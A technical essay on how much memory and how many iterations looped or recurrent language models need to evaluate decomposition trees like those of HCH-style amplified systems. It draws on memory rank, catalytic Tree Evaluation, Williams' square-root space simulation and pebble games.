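If the network starts with A, it holds at most three answers: the two leaves it is about to combine and one earlier result. If it starts with B, it must keep B's answer while it works through A, so it holds four when it reaches the leaves under E. If the network always starts with the child of higher rank, it never holds more answers than the rank plus one, since the rank doesn't count the newest answer.

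The choice of which branch to solve first matters most in lopsided trees, such as a chain of a thousand steps that each combine the previous result with a given number. The chain's memory rank is 1. A network working depth first holds at most two answers if it always starts with the long branch, but if it always starts with the given number, it accumulates a thousand numbers before it can combine any of them.

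The memory rank of a tree is low even in the worst case. A tree of rank k must contain two separate branches of rank k − 1, so each additional rank at least doubles the tree's minimum size. A tree with n nodes therefore has rank at most log₂ n, which is at most 29 for a billion nodes.

For trees with more than two children per node, the definition orders the children from highest to lowest rank and adds 0 to the first rank, 1 to the second, 2 to the third and so on. The memory rank is the largest of these sums. In the tree with b = 3 and D = 6, each level adds 2, so the rank is 12. Including the newest answer brings the total to 13 answers, the same as before.

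Some operations require holding fewer answers at once. To find the best match among three answers, a network can compare the first two, keep the better one and compare it with the third. Yehudai and colleagues believe they could extend their construction this way, but they leave the details to future work. Each level would then add only 1 to the rank, and the maximum in the example would fall from 13 answers to 7. Whether a person can combine answers this way depends on the question. Someone looking for the cheapest of three bus routes can drop the more expensive of the first two before checking the third, but someone judging whether three routes work well together needs to see all of them.

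### How much of this is necessary

Yehudai and colleagues prove that a hidden state sized according to the memory rank is enough. A five-layer recurrent network whose hidden state grows in length in proportion to log n can solve every compositional reasoning question on a binary tree if the nodes arrive in the best order. They also show that the number of bits in the state must be at least proportional to the memory rank.

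For a full binary tree, the lower bound follows from what the network must store when it reaches the last leaf. At each level of the path from that leaf to the root, a neighbouring branch joins the path. The network has already read all the leaves of these branches, and each branch could be true or false. The nodes on the path determine which of these values affect the root, so the network must store one bit for each level. For an uneven tree, the proof uses a full binary tree inside it, with as many levels as the memory rank, and makes all other nodes pass answers along unchanged.

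This argument works only if the network has not yet read the nodes on the path. If it had, it could replace all those bits with a two-entry table that gives the root's answer for each value of the last leaf, true or false. Yehudai and colleagues state the theorem for any order of the nodes, but their proof supports it only for orders in which parents come after their children, which include the best order.

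A bad order can require far more memory. The proof uses a problem from communication complexity called set disjointness. Alice and Bob each have a list of n zeros and ones, and they want to know whether both have a 1 in the same position. Andrew Yao showed in 1979 that they may have to exchange at least n bits, whatever method they agree on.

Yehudai and colleagues turn this problem into a tree by placing each pair of corresponding entries under an "and" node. "Or" nodes connect these to the root, so the root is true exactly when Alice and Bob share a 1. The network reads all of Alice's entries first and then all of Bob's. When it starts Bob's list, its only information about Alice's list is in its hidden state. If n bits are necessary and the hidden state is the only message, the state must have at least n bits. In a tree of 1,023 nodes, each list has 256 entries, so the state needs at least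 256 bits. If the network read the entries in the best order, it would never hold more than 10 one-bit answers, along with their depth.

The lower bound in the bad order depends on the network reading its input only once. If it could read the same list twice, its state would pass from Alice to Bob, back to Alice and to Bob again. Three messages would share the 256 bits, so the argument would require only 86 bits per message. A looped transformer can use attention to consult any part of the input in every iteration, so it can take the leaves in the best order even if the prompt lists them in the worst. For a loop, then, memory rank gives an amount of memory that is enough when the tree is in the prompt. The loop may need less, since it might be able to return to the input and work out an answer again instead of storing it.

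A fixed state can also be large. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with seven billion parameters in which three quarters of the layers are recurrent. One of these layers carries about 550,000 numbers, or 8.8 million bits, from token to token, however long the text is. That is nominally enough for 44,000 answers of 200 bits, which would cover either schedule for the tree with D = 6, but only the depth-first one for D = 12. The layer may not be able to use all of that capacity, though. Merrill and colleagues note that recurrent networks struggle to copy and recall text because their state is bounded, which is why their model keeps some attention layers.

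### Keeping track of unfinished branches

The depth-first schedule needs little memory, but whenever the model finishes a branch, it has to return to the question it suspended most recently and retrieve the right answers. In the level-by-level schedule, the model processes all the questions on a level at the same time and in the same way.

In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared breadth-first search, which explores many options side by side, with depth-first search. They used the game Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 10 from 2, 3 and 5. They trained 54 ordinary transformers to write out searches, including the dead ends. Some models learned from breadth-first searches, some from depth-first searches, and some from a mixture. The researchers argue that a model can explore independent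 options in parallel, but that backtracking through a deep tree requires something like a stack. They conclude that deeper trees need more layers and that greater width can't replace them.

Their proof assumes part of that conclusion, namely that the number of layers limits how deep a tree the model can handle in one pass. The experiments add little support. Doubling the models' width changed the best accuracy on the depth-first problems from 53.15 to 52.95 per cent with 12 layers, and from 52.8 to 53.4 per cent with 24. But the models could write at most 512 tokens. Within that limit, even the searches used as training examples reach the target on only 46 to 49 per cent of the test problems, so extra width may have had little room to improve accuracy. The models also wrote their searches down, so they could look up unfinished branches in the text instead of holding them in a hidden state.

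Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues is closer to the comparison between a slow amplified system and a fast model. They gave eight publicly available language models tasks with tool calls nested eight levels deep, where the result of one call is the input to the next. Given the whole task at once, the models got between 1 and 15 per cent right. When each model call handled a single level, accuracy rose to between 43 and 99 per cent. Splitting the task gave each model call fewer steps to carry out and fewer results to keep track of, so either change, or both, could explain the improvement.

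## Recomputing answers instead of storing them

Complexity theorists have found ways to combine two answers without setting aside memory for either. This counts against premise 3, which is that a model cannot save memory by discarding an answer and recomputing it later. The simplest way of doing this does fail. To find x = f(y, z), suppose the model computes y, discards it and computes z. It must then keep z in memory while it computes y again.

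### Five states for a true-or-false formula

In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that a program with only five states can evaluate any true-or-false formula of depth D in at most 4ᴰ steps. At each step, the program looks up one input value. If the value is true, the program changes state according to a fixed rule. Otherwise, it stays in the same state.

The program for "a and b" uses two rules. Rule G moves the token along the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1, and rule H moves it along the cycle 1 → 3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 1. The token starts on square 1.

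1. If a is true, apply G.
2. If b is true, apply H.
3. If a is true, apply G backwards.
4. If b is true, apply H backwards.

If both are true, the token goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, then to 5 and then to 3. If only a is true, steps 1 and 3 cancel and the token ends on square 1. If only b is true, steps 2 and 4 cancel in the same way. The token therefore ends on square 3 if "a and b" is true and on square 1 if it is false. This works because G followed by H has a different effect from H followed by G. Mathematicians call the combined effect of the four steps a commutator.

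When a and b are both true, the four steps together move the token along another cycle through all five squares, 1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1. The program can therefore serve as a single rule in a larger program. A program for "(a and b) and (c and d)" replaces each of the four steps with a four-step program, with the squares renumbered to produce the right cycle. "Not" adds no steps, and "or" can be built from "and" and "not". Each level multiplies the number of steps by four, so D levels take 4ᴰ steps.

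The token's position takes three bits, but the program also needs a 2D-bit counter to track its current step. At D = 10, it runs for up to 1,048,576 steps and needs 20 bits for the counter, or 23 in total. The depth-first schedule visits 2,047 questions. It stores up to 11 one-bit answers and needs another 11 bits to track its place in the tree, or 22 in total. So Barrington's program takes about 500 times as many steps and saves no memory overall.

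Recomputing answers changes what the memory contains. Only three bits depend on the answers, however deep the formula is, and the iteration counter runs through the same numbers every time. A looped model would have to keep this counter in its state, unless something outside the loop supplied the iteration number. The counter takes up all the memory the method saves when answers are one bit long, but the method can save more when they are longer.

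### The Tree Evaluation problem

Cook, McKenzie and colleagues (2010), in *Pebbles and Branching Programs for Tree Evaluation*, introduced a problem that they expected could not be solved without a stack of stored answers. The input is a full binary tree in which every node has a number from 1 to k. The leaves' numbers are given, and every other node has a table that determines its number from those of its two children. The goal is to find the root's number. The task with the definitions is similar, with k = 8, except that all its variables share one table.

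An answer has m = log₂ k bits, so a depth-first stack takes (D + 1) · m bits. Cook and colleagues conjectured that no method can evaluate the tree using memory proportional to D + m, which is roughly the logarithm of the input's length n. With D = m = 20, the stack takes 420 bits, while D + m is 40. If D and m both grow like log n, the stack grows like (log n)². A proof of the conjecture would have settled a long-standing question by showing that some problems solvable in polynomial time can't be solved in logarithmic memory.

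The intuition behind the conjecture is close to premise 3. While a program works on the second branch, the answer from the first takes up m bits and seems to contribute nothing. In 2014, Buhrman and colleagues challenged this intuition with a model called catalytic computation, in which a program gets a little free memory and a larger memory already full of other data. The program may change these data while it works but must restore them by the end, much as a catalyst comes out of a chemical reaction unchanged. The researchers showed that this full memory can help the program.

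### Computing in full registers

James Cook (not Stephen Cook, the first author of the 2010 paper) and Mertz applied the idea to trees in *Catalytic Approaches to the Tree Evaluation Problem* (2020). Their basic building block uses three registers, or memory cells. Suppose the left register L contains 5, the right register R contains 2 and the parent's register P contains 7, all left over from other work. The left child's answer is 3, the right child's is 4, and the parent's rule is to multiply them. The program must add 12 to P and leave L and R as it found them.

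| Step | L | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 1. Add the left answer to L | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| 2. Subtract L × R from P | 8 | 2 | −9 |
| 3. Add the right answer to R | 8 | 6 | −9 |
| 4. Add L × R to P | 8 | 6 | 39 |
| 5. Subtract the left answer from L | 5 | 6 | 39 |
| 6. Subtract L × R from P | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 7. Subtract the right answer from R | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| 8. Add L × R to P | 5 | 2 | 19 |

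P has gone from 7 to 19, and the other two registers hold their original values again. Steps 1, 3, 5 and 7 follow the pattern of Barrington's program: left, right, undo left, undo right.

The eight steps save memory because they work whatever the registers contain at the start. In step 3, the right answer may depend on a large branch. The program can use L and P as working registers for that branch, even though both contain data it still needs, because it restores them by the end of the step. A whole tree of multiplications therefore needs only three registers and a record of the current step at each level. (In practice the arithmetic is modular, so that the numbers can't grow.) But the program works out each child's answer twice, so the number of calls again grows as 4ᴰ.

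Most tables don't describe multiplication, so the method first turns each table into a polynomial. For single bits, "and" becomes ab and "or" becomes a + b − ab. For longer answers, the polynomial has one variable per bit and a term for every possible pair of child answers. The polynomial agrees with the table when its inputs are real answers, and it is also defined for the mixtures of answers and old data that appear in the registers.

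In a later paper, *Tree Evaluation is in Space O(log n · log log n)*, Cook and Mertz remove the old data more efficiently. They evaluate the polynomial in several rounds, each time multiplying the old contents of L and R by a different number before adding the answers. They choose these multipliers so that the effects of the old contents cancel out over all rounds.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5. L contains 1, R contains 3, and the answers are again 3 and 4.

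| Multiplier | L: multiplier × 1 + 3 | R: multiplier × 3 + 4 | L × R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The average of the four products is 2, which is also the remainder when 3 × 4 is divided by 5. Other starting contents would give different products with the same average modulo 5.

The number of rounds only has to exceed the degree of the polynomial, which is at most 2m in a binary tree. Counting rounds therefore takes about log m bits per level, and all levels share the same registers. The total memory grows as m + D · log m, compared with m · D for the stack. If D and m both grow like log n, the total grows as log n · log log n. Goldreich's *Solving Tree Evaluation in o(log n · log log n) space* has since lowered this bound slightly. Whether log n is enough remains open.

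For shallow trees, the stack still takes less memory. In the example tree from the last section, each question has three subquestions and each answer has 200 bits. A simple version of the catalytic method needs about 8,000 bits for registers at any depth, plus about 13 bits per level to keep track of the calculation. A depth-first stack needs 200 bits plus 400 per level. By this rough count, the catalytic method uses less memory only in trees more than about twenty levels deep.

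Recomputing also gains little in lopsided trees. *On the complexity of computing Strahler numbers* (2025) notes that the depth of an unbalanced tree can grow in proportion to its size. For the chain of a thousand steps from the last section, the method would need a thousand counters, while a depth-first schedule in the best order holds only two answers. Balancing the tree first would raise the number of possible values per node from k to kᵏ. The model can balance the chain with eight values this way by storing each step as a 24-bit table, but for a 200-bit answer the table would have 2²⁰⁰ entries.

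### What the saving costs in time

In the example tree with six levels of splitting, the simple version takes 1,023 rounds per question and calls each of the three subquestions twice per round. That makes 6,138 calls per question and about 5 × 10²² calls to the bottom row. By comparison, the depth-first schedule visits 1,093 questions altogether. In general, the method's running time grows as n to a power proportional to log log n, so it increases faster than any polynomial in n.

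*Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, February 2026) showed that a program can avoid the extra time if it is allowed to borrow more memory. Here is their comparison of three methods, leaving out constant factors.

| Method | Free memory | Borrowed memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and Mertz, 2020 | log n | √n | polynomial |
| Cook and Mertz, later paper | log n · log log n | none | n^(log log n) |
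| Henzinger and colleagues | log n | 2^((log n)^ε) | polynomial |

Here ε can be any positive number, so the borrowed memory grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as √n. The method adapts a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval, which lets a user read one entry of a database without revealing which one. The user hides the entry's position by adding random numbers to it. In Tree Evaluation, the table serves as the database, the child answers give the position, and the old contents of the registers hide it in place of the random numbers.

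For a looped model, borrowed memory still counts towards the state size M, so borrowing helps only if the state has to hold other data anyway. For example, a sequence-state loop that has read a long document might borrow the vectors that contain facts about the document. This would reduce the free memory it needs, but it would have to restore every borrowed number before it needs those facts.

In an April 2026 preprint, *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling*, Asadi and Cleve claim a stronger result, that tree evaluation can be done in polynomial time with about (log n)^(1+ε) total memory. Their method cuts the tree into blocks a few levels deep. While working on a block, it keeps all the answers that enter the block mixed into borrowed registers, so it recomputes them less often.

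Asadi and Cleve's proof appears to have a gap. The registers' old contents cancel only if the polynomial for a whole block has a low enough degree. The proof uses the degree of the simplest polynomial that fits the block's true answers, but the procedure feeds each node's polynomial into the next, which can produce a much higher degree. The difference doesn't matter when each value c is 0 or 1, because then c² equals c, but the registers contain other values too. Henzinger and colleagues, in a later revision of their own paper, still list it as an open question whether polynomial time is possible with memory that grows as (log n)^k for some k below 2.

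### Square-root memory for long computations

The most general result from this work applies to all computations, whether or not they start out as trees. In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, Williams (2025) proved that if a multitape Turing machine (a standard theoretical model of a computer that keeps its data on several tapes) can solve a problem in t steps, then a machine with memory proportional to √(t · log t) can solve it too. The previous bound, t / log t, was fifty years old. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the new bound is about 6 million and the old one about 25 billion.

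Williams cuts the run into blocks of s steps. A block can change only about s symbols on the tapes, and what it writes depends on the results of just a few earlier blocks. The run thus becomes a decomposition tree in which each subquestion is what one block wrote. The tree has about t/s levels, and each answer has about s bits. A depth-first stack would need (t/s) · s = t bits, which saves no memory. Cook and Mertz's method needs about s + (t/s) · log s bits. This is smallest when the two terms are equal, at s ≈ √(t · log t).

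Later blocks often depend on the same earlier block, which makes it a shared subquestion. The simulation recomputes that block's result in every branch instead of storing it. According to Henzinger and colleagues, the running time for a computation of t steps is exponential in √(t · log t), which is about 4,500 when t is one million.

The theorem shows that a computation's memory need not grow almost in proportion to its number of steps. But Williams could not extend it to machines that can jump to any memory address, except where the pattern of jumps can be calculated in advance.

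### Combining steps that rest on judgement

To use the catalytic method, a trained loop would first need polynomials for its combining steps. Williams notes that the method treats these steps as black boxes, so it doesn't require a formula for them. Without a formula, though, it has to go through a step's entire table, which has one entry for each combination of subanswers. The table has 64 entries in the task with the definitions, but 2⁶⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, for a question with three subanswers of 200 bits each.

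An amplified system never produces such a table. The person at the top of the public transport example would judge only the three reports on usefulness, cost and risk that she received. The catalytic method would also require her verdict on every other possible set of three reports, most of them gibberish. She would have to give the same verdict each time she saw the same set, because otherwise the old contents of the registers would not cancel.

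If the combining rule has a short formula, as "and", "or" and addition do, the method can skip the table. Williams gives a reason to doubt that a general shortcut exists. A fast way to evaluate the standard polynomial for any rule written as a list of true-or-false conditions would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which conjectures that no algorithm is much faster than trying every possibility at testing whether such conditions can all hold together. He adds that other polynomials for the same rule might be easier to evaluate.

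The arithmetic also has to be exact. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in neural networks, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to a register that holds 256 and then subtracting it leaves 255. Errors like this would build up, since the method adds and subtracts each answer many times. A model can avoid them by rounding its state to a small set of exact symbols, but each number then stores fewer bits. The looped transformer by Ito and colleagues does this rounding in every iteration.

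A trained block will produce some output for any vectors, including mixtures of answers and old data. For the method to work, its outputs for these mixtures would have to lie on a polynomial of low degree. A block could match the amplified system's answer for every real pair of subanswers without meeting this condition, and its outputs for the mixtures might then not cancel.

### When a model may combine only true answers

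Cook and colleagues call a program "thrifty" if it looks up a node's table only at the true answers of the node's children. An amplified system is thrifty by design because a person combines only the subanswers they receive. A looped model would also be thrifty if it emulated the system in the strong sense, working out the same intermediate answers and combining them in the same way.

For thrifty programs, premise 3 holds. Cook and colleagues represent a program as a set of states. In each state, the program reads one item of the input, which determines the next state. A program with S states needs log₂ S bits of memory, not counting the input. They proved that a deterministic thrifty program for a full binary tree needs a number of states proportional to k^(D+1). *Pebbling and Branching Programs Solving the Tree Evaluation Problem* (2010) removed the remaining constant, showing that the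 program needs at least k^(D+1) states for every k and every depth. This takes (D + 1) · m bits, exactly the memory that the depth-first schedule needs for its answers. With eight possible values and nine levels of splitting, that is 30 bits.

Thrifty programs may recompute an answer any number of times, so recomputing alone does not save memory. Reading the whole table does not save memory by itself either. *Pebbling Arguments for Tree Evaluation* (2013) proves the same bound for deterministic programs that may look up any entry, true or not, but may read each item of the input only once. Cook and Mertz explain that their method avoids both bounds because it recomputes answers many times and uses every entry of every table.

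The bound for thrifty programs covers the worst case, in which the program must be correct for every possible table. A looped model that has learned one particular combining rule can use regularities in that rule, for example by skipping a branch when the other branch's answer alone determines the result. The bound also does not apply to a model that finds the root answer in some entirely different way, because such a model is not thrifty.

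Premise 3 is therefore not true of every possible method, but it holds in the worst case for a model that, like the amplified system, combines only true subanswers. Even then, the model needs no more memory for answers than the depth-first schedule already uses.

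## Whether more iterations can make up for a small state

In the tree with three subquestions per question and six levels of splitting, a model that runs for 607 iterations instead of 7 needs to store only 13 answers instead of 729. Extra iterations can therefore replace some of the state, contrary to premise 4. The premise does hold when the state is too small for even the method that needs the least storage, because running longer then doesn't help. This minimum size is small for trees, but it can be much larger when branches share subquestions.

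### Running the loop on a small computer

Zhang proves that a compressed loop can solve only problems that an ordinary computer can solve with memory proportional to

s · d · p + log n + log T

The first term, M, is the size of the state, n is the length of the input, and T is the number of iterations. The computer can reread the input any number of times, and the input doesn't count as memory. The proof gives a method for running the loop on this computer.

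1. **Store the slots.** The computer keeps two copies of them, because slots can read one another during an update and must see the old values.
2. **Stream over the input.** To update a slot, the computer needs to know how strongly that slot attends to each token. Storing n attention scores would take too much memory, so it goes through the tokens three times. It finds the highest score on the first pass, adds up the attention weights on the second and adds up the weighted vectors on the third. On each pass it works out every score again.
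3. **Overwrite.** The new slots replace the old ones, and the computer reuses its working memory for the next iteration.
4. **Count.** A counter of log₂ T bits records how many iterations are done.

The loop in the earlier example has 8 slots and 262,144 bits of state, so the two copies take 524,288 bits. With an input of 1,000 tokens, the computer needs 10 more bits to track its place in the input, plus some working registers. Running the loop a billion times instead of once adds only a 30-bit counter.

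The second step works because a compressed loop never changes the vectors at the input positions, so the computer can recompute each vector from its token. A sequence-state loop changes those vectors in every iteration, so the computer would have to store all n of them, and the first term would become n · d · p.

Zhang also sketches the converse. If a computation needs w bits of memory and τ steps, a loop with about w bits of state can carry it out in τ iterations, provided its block can perform one step. The loop needs enough state for some method of solving the problem and enough iterations for that method to finish.

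A similar constraint appears when a looped model also writes tokens. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) construct a model that simulates L steps of a Turing machine inside the loop for each token it writes. It writes L times fewer tokens than a model that doesn't loop, and attends to a stretch of text L times shorter. But it keeps a separate cache for each iteration, so it needs as much total storage as the model that doesn't loop, and as many passes through the block. For a machine with 10,000 memory cells and L = 100, ignoring constant factors, the model attends to 100 tokens and stores 100 cache entries for each token, or 10,000 in total. The construction assumes that the cache already contains the input in the right arrangement, and Zhou and Lu don't claim that training would find such a model.

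### When a loop starts to repeat itself

The number of useful iterations is also limited. A state of M bits has 2ᴹ possible values, so the loop must return to an earlier state within 2ᴹ iterations. If the block is deterministic, the current state and the unchanging input determine every later state, so the loop then repeats the same cycle. For example, a deterministic loop with three bits of state can reach no new states after eight iterations.

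This limit is irrelevant at realistic state sizes. A 262,144-bit state has 2²⁶²¹⁴⁴ possible values, a number with 78,914 digits. A loop running a billion iterations per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10²⁶ iterations, and 89 bits would be enough to give each one a different state.

The argument also assumes that the block receives nothing new between iterations. If it receives the iteration number or fresh random noise, the loop can return to an earlier state without repeating what came after it. A trained loop may also start repeating long before the size of its state forces it to. Zhang cites an analysis by Blayney and colleagues that found looped language models settling into cyclic patterns. Such a model stops making progress because of what it has learned, and its state may still have room for more information.

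### Problems that need a longer scratchpad

To show that a compressed loop fails on a problem, one has to show that the problem needs more memory than the loop has. Nobody has proved that any problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, needs more than logarithmic memory. Zhang therefore relies on the standard but unproven assumption that some problems in P can't be solved with polylogarithmic memory, meaning memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of log n.

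The result concerns P-complete problems, which are the hardest in P. A program with logarithmic memory can translate every other problem in P into each of them. If a compressed loop with polylogarithmic state solved a P-complete problem, a computer with polylogarithmic memory could run that loop and solve every other problem in P by translating it first. The translation might be too long to store, but the computer could recompute each symbol whenever the loop needed to read it. All of P would then need only polylogarithmic memory, which contradicts the assumption.

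A model with a scratchpad can solve these problems by writing polynomially many tokens, as Zhang concludes from earlier work by Li and colleagues and by Merrill and Sabharwal. To evaluate a long list of logic gates, for example, the model can write down each gate's output in turn and look it up when a later gate uses it as input.

The separation between the loop and the scratchpad holds under several conditions:

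- The loop's state is polylogarithmic, and so is log T. This allows more than polynomially many iterations, such as n raised to the power log n.
- Each number in the state has at most about log n bits, and a program with logarithmic memory can generate the model's weights for any input length.
- The loop is deterministic and carries nothing at the input positions. Sequence-state loops and loops with added blank tokens are outside the theorem.
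- The input can grow without limit.

The last condition makes the theorem hard to apply to any particular model. For 1,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 10, and even its fifth power is only about 100,000. A loop with 262,144 bits of state exceeds that, so the theorem doesn't rule anything out at this length.

Zhang's preprint has not gone through peer review, but its proof of the memory bound is short and uses standard techniques. For the simplest compressed loop, the separation also holds under a weaker assumption than the paper's. If the number of slots and their length stay fixed while p grows like log n, the whole state has only about log n bits. With polynomially many iterations, the separation then follows if some problem in P needs more than logarithmic memory.

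### Why written-out formulas are easy

Evaluating a true-or-false formula that is written out in full takes only logarithmic memory, so evaluating a decomposition tree of this form is almost certainly not P-complete. If it were, the separation would count strongly against small states.

A program can evaluate the formula (a and b) or (c and not d) from left to right. Suppose a and c are true and b and d are false. The program reads a, which is true, so it goes on to b. Because b is false, the first bracket is false, and the program moves to the second. There c is true, so it goes on to "not d", which is also true. The second bracket is therefore true, and so is the formula.

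The program doesn't have to store the value of a while it reads b, because it reads b only if a is true. Similarly, it reaches the second bracket only if the first was false. Its position in the formula therefore encodes all the answers it would otherwise have to store.

Storing a position in a formula of a million symbols takes 20 bits. The program needs about 20 more to count brackets, which lets it find where the next part begins, and a few to store the value it has just computed. A compressed loop has ample room for this, and it can use attention to look up the symbol at its current position.

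The trick depends on "and" and "or", where one answer can determine the result. When the model has to combine longer answers, it must usually store some of them. But a binary tree with n questions has memory rank at most log₂ n, so a depth-first schedule in the best order holds at most log₂ n + 1 answers at once. If each answer's length is polylogarithmic in n, so is the total length of the stored answers. This also holds for any other fixed number of subquestions per question. Zhang's separation therefore never applies to evaluating a written-out tree of this kind, however large.

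### Shared subquestions and the pebble game

Circuit evaluation is the standard example of a P-complete problem. A circuit is a list of logic gates in which a gate's output can feed several others, whereas in a formula it feeds only one. A circuit is therefore a formula in which subquestions can be shared.

The task with the definitions can encode circuit evaluation, since its variables can share subquestions. If the table for f computes "not both" on two of its eight numbers, with one standing for true and the other for false, a list of definitions can describe any circuit. Evaluating lists of arbitrary length is then P-complete. The version in the 2018 experiments was small, however, and all 64 of its values together take only 192 bits.

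A small graph shows what sharing changes:

- top question f, which needs d and e
- d, which needs a and b
- e, which needs b and c
- a, b and c, which the input answers directly

The graph has six questions. A tree would have seven, because b would appear once under d and once under e. The model can either store b's answer until it has worked out both d and e, or discard it and look it up again. Looking it up again takes only one extra step here, but the number of extra steps grows quickly in larger graphs. This graph is a pyramid of height 2. A pyramid of height 30, with 31 questions at the bottom and one fewer on each level above, has 496 questions as a graph and about 2.1 billion when written out as a tree.

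Complexity theorists study this choice with the pebble game, which Nordström (2015) surveys in *New Wine into Old Wineskins*. A pebble on a question means that its answer is in memory. The player may put a pebble on a question only when all its subquestions have pebbles, so a question with no subquestions can receive one at any time. The player may also remove a pebble at any time. The goal is to put a pebble on the top question while using as few pebbles at once as possible.

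A full binary tree of height h needs h + 2 pebbles, one more than the count for the depth-first schedule, because in the game a new answer needs its own pebble while its two subanswers are still in memory. A pyramid of height h also needs h + 2. The player can fill the bottom row and then move the pebbles up one level at a time, using one spare. At height 30, this takes 496 placements, and the player works out each answer only once.

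The proof that no strategy works with fewer pebbles starts from the first moment when every path from the bottom of the pyramid to the top has a pebble on it. The last path to be blocked must have received its pebble at the bottom. At each of the h levels above, another path from the bottom joins it, and the player must already have blocked each of these joining paths with a separate pebble. That makes h + 1 pebbles, and the next placement brings the total to h + 2.

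At the same height, the pyramid and the tree need the same number of pebbles, but the pyramid has far fewer questions, so it needs much more memory relative to its size. Some other graphs need even more. Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant proved in the 1970s that a number of pebbles proportional to n / log n is enough for any graph of n questions if the number of subquestions per question is limited. Paul, Tarjan and Celoni showed in *Space bounds for a game on graphs* (1976) that some graphs need that many, up to a constant factor.

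| Structure with about a million questions | Answers held at once |
|---|---|
| Full binary tree | 21 |
| Pyramid | 1,415 |
| Hardest graphs, ignoring constant factors | 50,000 |

At 200 bits per answer, these come to about 4,200 bits, 283,000 bits and 10 million bits. Only the first would fit into the 262,144-bit loop. Mathematicians designed the hardest graphs to be hard, so they show the worst case of sharing rather than the typical one. For example, if each variable in a list depends on the two before it, almost every answer is used twice, but a model that works through the list in order needs to hold only three answers at once.

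The limit on subquestions matters for amplified systems that split a question into many parts. *A universal bound on the space complexity of Directed Acyclic Graph computations* (2024) covers this case. If there are E links between questions and no question has more than b subquestions, a number of pebbles proportional to E / log E + b is enough. The b term is unavoidable because a question with b subquestions needs all b answers at once.

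### Buying back memory with time

A model can always treat the graph as a tree, working depth first and recomputing each shared answer every time it needs it. The memory it needs then depends on the height of the graph, as it does for a tree, and only the number of steps increases.

Suppose each question splits into two, through 30 levels, but branches share so many subquestions that no level has more than 1,000 different ones. The graph then has at most 22,023 questions. If the model works level by level and keeps each answer until the next level is complete, it holds up to 2,000 answers. At 200 bits each, they take 400,000 bits, which is too much for a loop whose state holds 262,144 bits. If the model treats the graph as a tree, it needs room for only 32 answers, or 6,400 bits, but it visits about 2.1 billion questions. More iterations can therefore make up for a small state in this example,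 but the model needs nearly 100,000 times as many steps.

The saving is smaller when the graph is very deep, because a depth-first path through it is long. If the height is polylogarithmic in n, a loop with polylogarithmic state can still evaluate the graph by treating it as a tree. So Zhang's separation can apply only to deep graphs with shared nodes.

On such graphs, the method of Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant, which brings the number of pebbles down to about n / log n, can take exponentially many steps. Nordström reports a result of Lengauer and Tarjan that with about n / log log n pebbles, the player can finish any graph in polynomial time, but if the constant factor is somewhat smaller, some graphs take more than polynomial time. For a million questions, again ignoring constants, n / log log n is about 230,000.

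The time needed can also rise sharply when the state shrinks only slightly. Nordström describes graphs that take linear time with one number of pebbles and exponential time with slightly fewer. In other graphs, about log n pebbles are enough to finish, but finishing in polynomial time takes nearly √n. For a million questions, a loop would need to hold about 20 answers to finish at all and nearly 1,000 to finish in polynomial time. A loop might therefore have enough state for some schedule and still fail because that schedule takes too many iterations to finish in practice.

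A player never needs to repeat an arrangement of pebbles, so the number of possible arrangements limits the number of steps needed. This limit is useful when there are very few pebbles. Three pebbles on 1,000 questions have only about 167 million arrangements, and in general s pebbles on n questions have roughly nˢ. *On the Relative Strength of Pebbling and Resolution* (2010) concludes that a player never has to take exponentially many steps on a graph that can be pebbled with only polylogarithmically many pebbles.

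In the pebble game, a model must store whole answers and can combine only true ones. Without these restrictions, a model could use less memory. Williams applied Cook and Mertz's method for trees to circuits and showed that a circuit with s gates can be evaluated with only about √s bits of memory, times some power of log s. *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (2025) reduces this to √(s · log s). For a million gates, that is about 4,500 bits, compared with 50,000 for the hardest graphs in the pebble game. The running time can be exponential in the number of bits. 4,500 is still far above log s, which is 20, so the result is compatible with the assumption behind the separation.

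Extra state can't fully replace iterations on deep circuits either. Polynomially many blank tokens give a looped transformer a very large state. Svete and colleagues show that such a model with polylogarithmically many iterations solves the problems in the class NC, which parallel computers can solve in polylogarithmic time. If NC is smaller than P, as complexity theorists generally believe, that is too few iterations for the model to evaluate every circuit. Zhang concludes from earlier constructions that polynomially many positions and iterations are enough.

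### HCH runs out of time first

For HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves, the number of iterations is often a tighter limit than the size of the state. Suppose that the depth D of the tree, the number b of subquestions per question and the length of each message all grow polynomially with the length of the root question. A depth-first schedule holds at most b · D messages at once, which takes polynomial memory. If each person's own work takes polynomial time, it also fits into polynomial memory. A machine with polynomial memory can therefore evaluate the whole tree, but it may have to visit exponentially many questions.

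The game in which two players set 40 switches is a tree of this kind. In a depth-first schedule, the loop stores the current position of each switch, which takes 40 bits. As in a formula, it doesn't have to store the results of other branches, because it evaluates a player's second option only if the first one loses. It also needs a few bits for the latest result and enough memory to apply the rule that decides who has won.

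If the loop works through the tree depth first, even a tiny state is enough, but the number of iterations becomes the obstacle. With 40 switches, the tree has about 2.2 trillion questions, which would take 25 days at one question per iteration and a million iterations per second. With 80 switches, the loop would have to store 80 bits instead of 40, but it would need about 77 billion years.

If the rule can be any true-or-false formula, games like this are among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. So HCH can solve any problem in that class with polynomial depth.

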